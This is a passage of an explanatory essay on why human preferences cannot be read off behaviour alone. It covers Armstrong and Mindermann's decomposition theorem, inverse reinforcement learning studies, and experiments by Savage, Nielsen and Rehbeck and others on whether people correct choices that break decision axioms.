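| Cake in both places | Does what she wants, but loses her nerve near the bathroom scales | Fruit at home |
| Cake at parties, fruit at home | Always does what she wants | None |
| Fruit at parties, cake at home | Always does the opposite of what she wants | Both |

She eats the same things in every row. Most people would pick the first row if they heard that she was on a diet, but that description already includes a claim about what she wants.

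Every objective fits every policy under some planner. The proof pairs any objective with a planner that returns the woman's actual policy whatever objective it receives. The planner and objective form a decomposition of her policy because together they produce it. The same proof works for any other policy. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call it trivial.

The result doesn't depend on that one odd planner. A planner assigns one of four possible policies to each of the table's four objectives, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For any one objective, exactly 64 of them produce the woman's policy, because the policy for that objective is fixed and the policies for the other three can be anything. So an observer who starts out thinking that all 256 planners are equally likely, whatever the woman wants, will learn nothing about what she wants from what she eats.

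This matters to anyone who tries to help her. Suppose a friend orders her food in both places, and each dish scores 1 if it is what she wants and −1 if it isn't. Whatever the friend orders, both dishes are wrong under one of the four objectives, for a total of −2 when 2 was possible. If the friend tosses a coin for each dish, the average total is 0 under every objective. That is 2 short of the best result, half the worst possible shortfall of 4. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, in general, nobody can guarantee a shortfall smaller than half the worst possible.

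### Three decompositions that always fit

Three decompositions are available for any agent, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Objective | The woman's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her actual policy and ignores the objective | 0 for everything | None, because nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest number | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | None |
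| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest number | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Both choices |

The second row assigns 1 to cake at parties and to fruit at home, so the greedy planner picks each in that setting. Unlimited redescription leads to empty objectives like this one. An observer who accepted any of the three decompositions would have to say that either all of her choices were mistakes or none were.

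The perverse planner illustrates a general trick. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each objective as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

and reversing both the planner and the objective leaves the behaviour unchanged. If we reverse the account on which the woman wants fruit and gives in at parties, we get one on which she wants cake and goes against her own wishes at home. Each account treats as a success exactly what the other treats as a mistake.

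People whose choices vary are no harder to fit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one can always set the value of an action to the logarithm of its probability. Ben chose juice over tea 80% of the time, so juice gets ln 0.8 and tea gets ln 0.2. The logit rule then gives juice a probability of 0.8. The same method fits his other two pairs perfectly, and it would have fitted any other frequencies.

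### Why the simplest decomposition need not be the right one

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same evidence, and they usually prefer simpler ones (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a decomposition by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. A program for any decomposition becomes a program for the policy if we add one short instruction, to apply the planner to the objective. So the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for any of its decompositions.
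2. A program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate decomposition if we add another short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever this policy does and 0 to everything else".
3. So no decomposition can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

Suppose it takes a million bits to write down what a real person wants and how she thinks, and each added instruction takes 100 bits. A degenerate decomposition then takes at most 1,000,200 bits. If her behaviour can be written down in only 900,000 bits, a degenerate decomposition takes at most 900,100 and is much simpler than the right one.

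Reversing both a person's real aims and the planner that turns those aims into actions takes only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed explanation of their behaviour is about as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several ways to repair Occam's razor. We could limit the length of only the planner or only the objective, but each degenerate decomposition has one part that is almost empty and would pass a limit on that part. We could require the two parts to be about equally long. This excludes all three degenerate decompositions, but not a mixture in which the planner ignores the objective in some situations and is greedy in the others. We could also penalise slow programs. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this doesn't help either, since a planner that ignores its objective takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

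### What is proved and what is conjectured

The proof about simplicity assumes a programming language that can express the added instructions briefly. One could invent a language in which the right decomposition took a single symbol and every other decomposition took billions. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Nobody has a general account of which languages are reasonable, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a long-standing open problem. Still, the added instructions are very basic. A greedy planner just compares numbers and keeps the highest, so a language that needed a long program for that would be strange.

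The proof shows that no decomposition is much simpler than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the right decomposition is much more complex than these, and they give three informal arguments for it.

Their first argument is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right decomposition would have to include the strength of this bias for every person and product. But the bias makes the policy complex too, because the policy already has to specify what each person would pay after seeing each number.

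They also argue that people's judgements about rationality vary with their culture and even with the order of the questions, so choosing a decomposition takes information that the policy doesn't contain. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, make a similar but stronger claim, that the planner and objective together have strictly more information than the policy. That is true in the sense that someone who knows the policy may still not know which decomposition produced it. It doesn't follow that the decomposition takes longer to write down. Several formulas generate the first million digits of the square root of 2, so you can't tell from the digits which formula someone used, yet any of these formulas is far shorter than the list of digits. Similarly, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might be a description of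 what she wants and how she thinks.

Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long searched, without success, for a simple way to derive people's aims from their behaviour. This is some evidence that no simple way exists, but physicists haven't finished their search for the laws of nature either, and we don't conclude that those laws are more complex than a list of everything that happens.

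The conjecture may therefore be false. If so, the right decomposition could be the simplest, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer because of their added instructions. Even a small difference could matter, since each extra bit usually halves a program's prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand.

The reversed decomposition would still be a problem. A program that minimises cost and one that maximises utility are equally long, and the numbers in one are the negatives of the numbers in the other. We can't tell from their length whether a high number stands for something the agent wants or wants to avoid. We have to assume that people usually act for their aims rather than against them, as we did when we said that Anna made five errors rather than 25.

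### Assumptions that behaviour does not supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. These assumptions concern which objectives people are likely to have, or what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and we can't deduce them from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

The assumption that people usually serve their own aims rules out the perverse planner, but it doesn't settle what the woman wants. Davidson's principle of charity, which guides the joint attribution of beliefs and desires, is a stronger assumption, under which we interpret her as being as rational as we can. By itself, it favours the third row of the first table, in which she wants cake at parties and fruit at home, and never makes a mistake. To call the cake a mistake, we need another assumption, perhaps that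 a choice in front of a tempting dish is weaker evidence of what someone wants than a choice in her own kitchen. Most people would accept this about dieters, but they might not accept a similar assumption about a man who dances at parties and never at home.

Gorman and Armstrong give other examples of such assumptions, and think a full list would take far too long to write. We assume that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. We may also assume that a person's moral values should override her tastes when they conflict, or that she would want to be rid of her unconscious prejudices.

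These examples differ in kind. An observer could be factually wrong that people who shout are usually angry, but whether moral values should override tastes is not a fact about behaviour. The theorem shows only that neither sort of assumption follows from a policy, so some of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative may be ordinary psychological claims that need better evidence.

A case from their appendix shows how naturally people make these assumptions. Suppose someone drugs the woman, and she starts to eat cake at home. We could say that she now wants cake at home and is pursuing it rationally, or that she still wants fruit there and the drug is controlling her choices. Both accounts fit everything she does, but hardly anyone would give the first.

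### Speech, brains and new situations

Asking her what she wants doesn't by itself settle the question, because her answer is also part of her policy, and different decompositions explain it differently. If she says at the party that she really shouldn't have any cake, she may mean it, or she may want cake and also want to seem disciplined. Her words are good evidence if she is sincere and knows her own mind. We have good reason to believe this of most people most of the time, but we also rely on that assumption when we interpret the behaviour we would use to check it.

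Evidence from inside the agent is more promising, because the theorem concerns only what an agent does in each situation, not how the agent comes to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player called Alice, who has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two objectives that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want Bob's money and think, from the cards, that she is ahead, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he is ahead.

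If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which of two programs she was. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The code would settle what she wants, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Brains have no such labels, so an observer would have to work out what each part represents.

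Evidence from neuroscience could rule out some decompositions. If the dieter's brain compares the likely results of eating cake and eating fruit, and her choice changes when those results do, we can reject the decomposition in which she follows a fixed list of actions and wants nothing. But suppose neuroscientists find one process that responds to the sight of cake and another that tracks her weight, and show that the first prevails at parties. That would explain why she eats the cake, but calling this a failure of self-control rather than a case of her getting what she wants would take a further step.

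New situations can also help, although the theorem seems to exclude them by giving the observer the whole policy in advance. Real observers have seen only a few situations, so they can test a decomposition, like any proposed aim, by what it predicts about the next one. Suppose the cake at a party is in another room. We would expect the woman to eat fruit if she wants fruit but can't resist cake in front of her, and to go and get the cake if she wants cake at parties. Similarly, if Bob looked nervous, Alice's first program would still call, but her second would fold.

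These tests compare decompositions that the observer already considers plausible. If the woman leaves the cake in the other room, the observer can still say that she wanted it and was too shy to fetch it. If every planner is allowed, the observer can fit any objective to her behaviour by choosing a suitable planner, and a reversed decomposition will make the same predictions as the original in every situation.

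How much an observer learns from new situations depends on what he assumes about the planner. Suppose a man takes the bus to work each morning, and the observer assumes that the man is rational. The man may only want to get to work, or he may also enjoy the ride. If the route changes so that walking is quicker, his choice will help show which is true. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that, when the model of the agent is known, two environments are enough to identify the agent's objective up to a constant, provided they respond differently enough to its actions.

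Even if we assume that an agent is a noisy maximiser, its behaviour doesn't determine its preferences, beliefs and patience without further restrictions. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers describing these for an agent with ten situations and two actions in each, while its behaviour gives the observer only 10 probabilities. The same difficulty affects prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might still take in changed conditions, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain about its model of the world.

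Another reply is that people can tell aims from errors, since we constantly judge what others want and when they have slipped, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity. These assumptions explain how we attribute errors, but they don't guarantee that we are right. They also don't settle every case. Most of us would agree about the dieter, but we have no common intuition about which drink Ben likes best.

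One could try to replace these intuitions with resource rationality, arguing that each bias was the best use of limited mental resources in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely hard to do, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Assuming a particular kind of error

Researchers had tried to build such assumptions into their methods before the theorem. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for random noise and two systematic kinds of error, false beliefs and time-inconsistency. A time-inconsistent person makes plans she later abandons. In their model, she divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience.

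Suppose k is 1, and a diner sets out for a vegetarian café five steps away. After three steps, she passes a donut shop. The donut is worth 10 when she arrives and −6 one step later, for a total of 4. The café is worth 4 when she arrives and 6 one step later, for a total of 10.

| | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 | 4/6 + 6/7 = 1.5 |
| At the door of the donut shop | 10 − 6/2 = 7.0 | 4/3 + 6/4 = 2.8 |

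A diner heads for the café but ends up eating a donut. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change. A sophisticated diner foresees the change and takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

Their program compared many combinations of desires, beliefs, impatience and noise, using Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each was given the diner's route. In one test, the diner chose donuts on two trips and on a third went to the café by a route that avoided temptation. The program calculated a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the café trip as noise.

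Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 54 per cent inferred that the diner preferred the café. This was close to the program's answer, but the margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly divided. The result does suggest that many people don't assume that the option someone chooses most often is the one she likes best.

In two other experiments, people explained a single trip. In one, 120 people who already knew that the diner liked the café gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the other, 71 people who knew nothing about the diner wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that she preferred one donut shop to the other, or that she was wrong about which places were open. The program's three most likely explanations of each trip matched these people's.

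The diner was invented, so Evans and colleagues could not check whether either was right about what she wanted. They hoped later work would find a better standard than human judgement. Their model also counts the undiscounted values as what the diner really wants. Someone who thinks the diner's real preferences are the ones she has at the door of the donut shop could accept every number in the table and still deny that she made a mistake.

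Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much harm it does to get the planner wrong. They used simulated agents because they could not know a real person's true objective. If they had inferred it using mistaken assumptions about that person's biases, they could not have detected the mistake from the experiment. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism, in 20 small environments. An observer then tried to infer each agent's objective from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

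If the observer knew exactly how an agent was irrational, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make the agent's objective easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Suppose one person values tea 1 unit more than coffee and another values it 2 units more. If both are perfectly rational, both always choose tea, and we can't tell them apart. If both follow the logit rule, the first chooses tea 73 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent, so we can infer how strong their preferences are from how often they err by choosing coffee.

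Chan and colleagues found the same thing with simulated drivers, each of whom had one of four objectives. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between the same two cars, so an observer learned almost nothing about their objectives from watching them. Among drivers who planned three steps ahead, those whose objective strongly favoured speed swerved off the road to overtake. Watching these three-step drivers removed about as much uncertainty as narrowing four equally likely objectives down to two.

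An observer who mistakes systematic errors for random noise can do worse than one who ignores the agent's behaviour and keeps his initial guess. For example, a short-sighted agent may take a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer who expects only noise will conclude that she doesn't value the larger reward much more. He will become more confident of this each time she takes the small reward, whereas an observer who keeps his initial guess will stay uncertain.

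In many cases, it was enough for the observer to know the right kind of irrationality without knowing its degree. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as steep discounting when the agent actually had a limit on how far it looked ahead. An observer may therefore be able to infer what the dieter wants without measuring exactly how tempting she finds cake, though he still has to decide that temptation is the right kind of explanation.

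Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred objective becomes unreliable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method based on the wrong model of choice can still produce a well-defined objective, which may not be the agent's own. A precise answer therefore does not show that the observer has the right planner.

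Researchers have also continued to model more kinds of error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds the limits of human attention into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect people assumed their policies stayed fixed, and considers an agent who is still learning. Someone who orders a bad dish on her first visit to a restaurant and never orders it again may have had the same tastes throughout, and an observer who averages over all her visits will misjudge them.

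One can also assume the objective and infer the beliefs, as Kőszegi and Rabin did with the coin bets. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025, a different group from the chess study), who inferred what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances. They assumed that a server wants to win the game, and put some reasonable restrictions on what the server might believe. An observer can then say that a player who serves in the wrong direction has a false belief about what will win.

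## Whether the agent would correct the choice

A tennis player who learns he has been serving to the wrong side can start serving to the other. If he does, he agrees with the analysts that he was making a mistake, and they no longer have to rely only on their own assumptions about him. Some economists and decision theorists want to use this as a general test. They would show a person how her choices conflict and count a choice as a mistake if she then wants to change it.

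### Savage and the Allais problem

The American statistician Leonard Savage applied this test to himself in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He discussed a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais had devised in the early 1950s to challenge expected utility theory, which Savage was helping to develop. In the first choice, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain, while Gamble 2 gives a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second choice, Gamble 3 gives an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4 gives a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000.

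Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. If winning nothing has utility 0, his first answer implies

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000)

so 0.11 u($500,000) must be more than 0.10 u($2,500,000). His second answer implies that it is less.

Savage then imagined that each gamble was a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
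|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so he decided that only the other eleven tickets should matter. On those eleven, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2. He found that he preferred $500,000 to a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error", a remark that Nielsen and Rehbeck use as their epigraph. He granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense can't be wrong, but thought that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

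Savage relied on a version of the independence axiom, which requires that a choice between two gambles not depend on what they have in common. From the axiom he could conclude only that his answers were inconsistent. He could also have made them consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, so he had to consult his own taste to decide which answer to change. An observer can't tell which of Ben's choices is the mistake that makes his preferences among the drinks circular, but Ben may be able to tell by consulting his own taste.

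Someone else could study the table and keep both original answers because, as Tversky suggested of similar choices, winning nothing is worse for someone who has just turned down a certain prize. If she cares about that, the table leaves out part of what she is choosing between.

In 2010 the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that behaviour is irrational for a person if she would want to change it once someone had analysed it for her. The same pair of answers can therefore be irrational for Savage and rational for Allais. If most people who understood the analysis kept their answers, Gilboa's definition would count against expected utility theory as a standard of rationality for them.

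### Putting Savage's argument to other people

In the 1960s some theorists expected most people to react as Savage did. They thought people who broke the axioms had misunderstood them and would want to comply once the axioms were properly explained. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's, showed them written arguments for and against their answers, and let them choose again. Few people changed their answers.

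Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the test with a much larger sample and real payments. Violations of independence again persisted after people had read Savage's argument, according to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026). *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) adds that people's choices violated the axiom systematically after they read the arguments, but not before.

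By Gilboa's definition, then, some of these people may have been correcting answers that fitted expected utility theory. Few economists would call those answers errors. But if we count a revision as proof of error only when it brings a person closer to the theory, we are no longer letting her decide whether she made a mistake.

The design has another weakness. If an argument persuades someone about one particular pair of gambles, we still may not know whether she accepts the general rule. If she rejects the argument, she may still accept the rule but not see how it applies.

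### Endorsing a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore asked people about the rules first. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and covered six rules. Two were independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The other four were:

- Dominance: if one lottery gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount, choose it.
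- Independence: if you choose one lottery over another, make the same choice when someone mixes both with a third lottery in the same proportions.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, don't change your choice when someone replaces that part with a different one in both.
- Consistency: if the same pair comes up again, make the same choice.

The experimenters drew each rule with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30. Participants decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. For example, someone might pick her favourite of three lotteries and then face a choice between that lottery and one of the others. If she had accepted independence of irrelevant alternatives, she would automatically get her favourite again. The rule could apply to any lotteries in the range, so anyone who wanted to make exceptions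 had a reason to decline it.

People might accept a rule just to please the experimenter or to save effort. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule. Reversed transitivity, for example, says that if you choose black over grey and grey over white, you should get white rather than black. They mixed in six meaningless rules to make the pairs harder to notice.

Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries, most of which the experimenters had adapted from studies in which people broke the rules. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix, one choice was between $10 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $13.50. Another was between a 25 per cent chance of $10 and a 20 per cent chance of $13.50. The chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so independence requires participants to choose the same prize in both.

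Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had declined it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, for each conflict, participants saw the rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Any answer, original or revised, could count for payment. The table shows the percentage of participants who accepted each rule, the percentage who accepted its reverse, and what participants did when their choices conflicted with the rule.

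| | Accepted the rule | Accepted its reverse | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed their choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83 | 12 | 19 | 2 | 78 |
| Dominance | 90 | 9 | 49 | 21 | 29 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 11 | 17 | 5 | 66 |
| Independence | 83 | 14 | 47 | 16 | 34 |
| Branch independence | 82 | 15 | 41 | 0 | 55 |
| Consistency | 85 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 79 |
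| All | about 85 | about 10 | 37 | 13 | 47 |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that the mistake was in the choices in 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts, and in accepting the rule in 13 per cent. They draw no firm conclusion about the 37 per cent in which people changed nothing.

When people's choices conflicted with a reversed rule, they dropped the rule in 35 per cent of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent. So most of them weren't obeying whatever rule was on the screen, but some changed sensible choices to follow a rule that hardly anyone would defend.

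### Which rules people go back to

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed these data one rule at a time. They point out that the overall figures give more weight to rules with more questions and to people who broke many rules. They also object that the original tests treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people. After adjusting for these problems, they found that people were clearly more likely to revise in favour of a rule than in favour of its reverse for only two of the six rules, independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

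Nielsen and Rehbeck's own follow-up had already produced similar evidence for independence. The 500 people who took a shorter version online changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with independence and in the same share of conflicts with its reverse.

The comparison is less informative for some of the other rules. People fixed 79 per cent of their violations of consistency, which looks like correcting mistakes, but so few people accepted its reverse that there were only seven conflicts with the reverse rule, too few to establish a difference. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

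The result for transitivity also needs care, because 32 of the 41 conflicts with that rule came from a list of choices between one risky lottery and various sums of money. Someone broke transitivity if, for example, she took $14.50 over the lottery but the lottery over $15. The experimenters didn't ask people to reconcile this list with reversed transitivity, so the two revision rates come mostly from different questions. People seem to regret contradicting themselves about $14.50 and $15, but this is weak evidence about whether Tversky's employer would give up her rule for choosing between candidates.

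Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives, with 451 people in the United States. The results went in the same direction but were much weaker. People who broke the rule after accepting it fixed 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed rule. The corresponding figures in the original laboratory data were 71 and 17 per cent.

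The new sample also accepted the reversed rule much more often. In the experiment, 78 per cent accepted the rule and 51 per cent accepted its reverse, which would give them a lottery they had just passed over. Half of them are unlikely to have wanted this, and many probably misread the rule or weren't paying much attention. Their failure to revise is therefore weak evidence that they stood by their choices.

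### When people don't revise

Bayle and colleagues give two explanations for why people rarely correct violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, or they may find mixtures of lotteries so complicated that they can't see what they did wrong. Only the second would make their choices mistakes. In the laboratory, people who had accepted independence and then broken it dropped the axiom in only 16 per cent of cases and left the conflict unresolved in 47 per cent. If most of them had rejected the axiom, we would expect more of them to have dropped it.

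We can check this with the dominance questions, because it is hard to see why anyone would want the worse lottery. The table gives the chance of each prize in one of them.

| Prize | Worse lottery | Better lottery |
|---|---|---|
| $9.75 | 85% | 90% |
| $9.00 | 5% | none |
| $1.50 | none | 5% |
| $1.25 | 10% | 5% |

The better lottery gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. Participants saw each lottery as a list of three prizes, with two good prizes and one bad one in the worse lottery, and one good prize and two bad ones in the better lottery. Of the people who had accepted dominance, 59 chose the worse lottery. When the experimenters showed them that their choice conflicted with the rule, 27 kept both, 11 dropped the rule and only 20 switched to the better lottery.

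Nearly all of these 59 people had presumably made a mistake, since they were playing for money and chose a lottery that was likely to pay less. So a person can fail to correct a choice that she has good reason to correct. Gilboa's definition can allow for this by requiring that she understand the analysis, but then an experimenter has to find out whether she understands it.

Fatigue can also keep people from revising. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran another version in which participants paid $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule. More people accepted the rules, so there were more conflicts to consider. Participants left 33 per cent of conflicts unrevised at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65 per cent at the last.

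Some people may have understood everything and still wanted to keep both the rule and the exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite Gilboa and two colleagues, who argue that such conflicts are natural and that people sometimes follow the rule and sometimes the particular judgment, without giving up either in general. Someone can think that promises are binding and also that she should break this one. In the experiment, though, people who accepted a rule were having it determine their choices about unknown lotteries, with no chance to make an exception.

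### Violations on purpose

In a later version of their paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck made the axioms look too attractive. Almost any rule looks sensible beside its reverse, and coloured circles don't show why someone might want to break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, which excluded people who had disliked the rule from the start.

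Herweg and colleagues therefore left out the reversed rules and called the real ones "choice assistants". They tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence on 237 people in Bonn. At the end, all participants reviewed together the choices relevant to each rule, whether or not they had broken the rule.

In this experiment, a single random number determined the payoffs of both lotteries in a pair, so people could see what they might miss. One lottery gave a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9. The other gave the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9. The first is better by dominance, but for 20 of the 100 possible numbers, the first paid nothing when the other would have paid €30. Someone who dreaded missing €30 that way might deliberately take the second.

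Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing her choices to fit it. They called it intentional if she kept breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it. About a quarter of the 948 person-rule combinations fell into one of these groups, and nearly 70 per cent of those were intentional. Dominance was the exception, with roughly equal numbers of mistakes and intentional violations.

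The disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck is partly about which people to count. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had not endorsed a rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance.

Including those people is fairer to anyone who rejects the axioms, but it may overstate how many people do. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand her choice over to it. If she then breaks the rule by accident and clicks through the review without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues count her violation as intentional. The clearest cases, in which people endorsed a rule, broke it, and then withdrew their endorsement, make up about 29 per cent of the intentional violations.

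How the experimenters displayed the lotteries also mattered. About half of the participants broke dominance at least once. Herweg and colleagues then showed the same lotteries to another 112 people, listing only the prizes and their chances in order of size, and nobody broke dominance. The fuller display may have given people a reason to choose the worse lottery, or it may just have made the better one hard to recognise.

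These differences are a problem for any definition that depends on what a person would do after an analysis. Ben might correct his circle if he saw transitivity beside its reverse, but defend it if he saw what each choice made him give up. Unless one presentation is better than the other, there is no single fact about whether he would correct it.

### Understanding the options

One way to improve the test is to first check that people know what they are choosing. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a decision can go wrong. The person may misunderstand the options or their consequences, judge those consequences by the wrong objective, or fail to find the option that is best by her objective.

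They doubt that anyone can prove a failure of judgment. Suppose someone has a lot of sugary drinks. We could show that she has overlooked the health risks or has false beliefs about them, but those are misunderstandings. If she knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, we have no further facts to offer her. The same applies to someone who has studied Savage's table and still prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

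In the main experiment, 999 people made choices such as one between $16 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $30, and another between a 20 per cent chance of $16 and a 10 per cent chance of $30. Independence again requires people to choose the same prize both times. In some conditions, people had to fill in a table of each option's prizes and chances before choosing, and got 11 per cent of these tables wrong.

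People broke independence more when they had filled in the tables correctly. They then took the safer option 15 percentage points more often when it was certain than when both options were risky, compared with 8 points more often when their tables were incorrect. So these violations don't seem to come from misreading the gambles, since the difference should then have been smaller with correct tables. But a person can read each gamble correctly and still not notice how two choices are related.

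Bernheim and colleagues also considered asking people how confident they were in their choices. But people often reported low confidence because they didn't know whether they would win, or because they liked the options about equally. So someone who reports low confidence may not think she chose badly.

Some writers prefer to call a faulty choice "improvable" rather than a mistake. A choice is improvable if someone with the same information and objective, but unlimited ability to calculate, would choose differently. A quick rule of thumb may produce an improvable choice and still be the best use of a busy person's time. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, the experimenters found the conflicts and laid them out, so someone who accepts the correction may still have been right not to search for the conflict herself.

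### What a revision is evidence of

Someone who revises her choice may have recognised an error or given in to pressure. The instructions in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment included an example that many people "would find" desirable: if you like black more than grey, you should prefer a mixture of black and grey to grey alone. This is a special case of independence, and the instructions gave no similar support to its reverse.

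Two findings suggest that pressure is not the whole explanation. Nearly half of the participants were willing to give up $1 for the chance to have their revised choices count for at least one rule, which is more than politeness requires. Herweg and colleagues also describe experiments in which people reconsidered their choices without hearing about any axiom. Reconsidering generally made their choices fit expected utility theory better.

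It is harder to rule out that the person has formed a new preference. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices that broke the rule had troubled her most, and that she changed all of them to follow the rule. She may have discovered what she had wanted all along, or she may have had no preference in those cases and used the rule to decide. If she had no preference, her first answers did not fail to get her what she wanted, because she wanted nothing in particular.

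In the online experiment, participants took a test that measures whether people check an obvious but wrong answer before giving it. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36 per cent of cases and dropped it in 17 per cent, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If revisions came from insight, we might expect the higher scorers to revise in favour of the axiom more often. People who changed their choices also clicked sooner, after 28 seconds compared with 41 for those who dropped the axiom. They may have had a strong preference for the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, or they may have trusted the rule without thinking much about it.

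A person can also be wrong to accept the rule. Sen's dinner guest might accept independence of irrelevant alternatives when she sees it as a pattern of coloured circles. Suppose someone later shows her that she took an apple when there were two but refused the last one. She will drop the rule if she thinks of manners, but if she is flustered, she may correct her choice by promising to take the last apple in future, even though she was right to refuse it.

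We could guard against this by counting a revision only if it lasts. Savage's did. He defended it in print, though he admitted that his first answers still attracted him. Nielsen and Rehbeck leave open whether people's choices would stabilize over several rounds of revision. If someone changed her choices on Monday and changed them back on Tuesday after hearing the other side, we would have no reason to treat Monday's revised choices as the correct ones.

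### The inner rational agent

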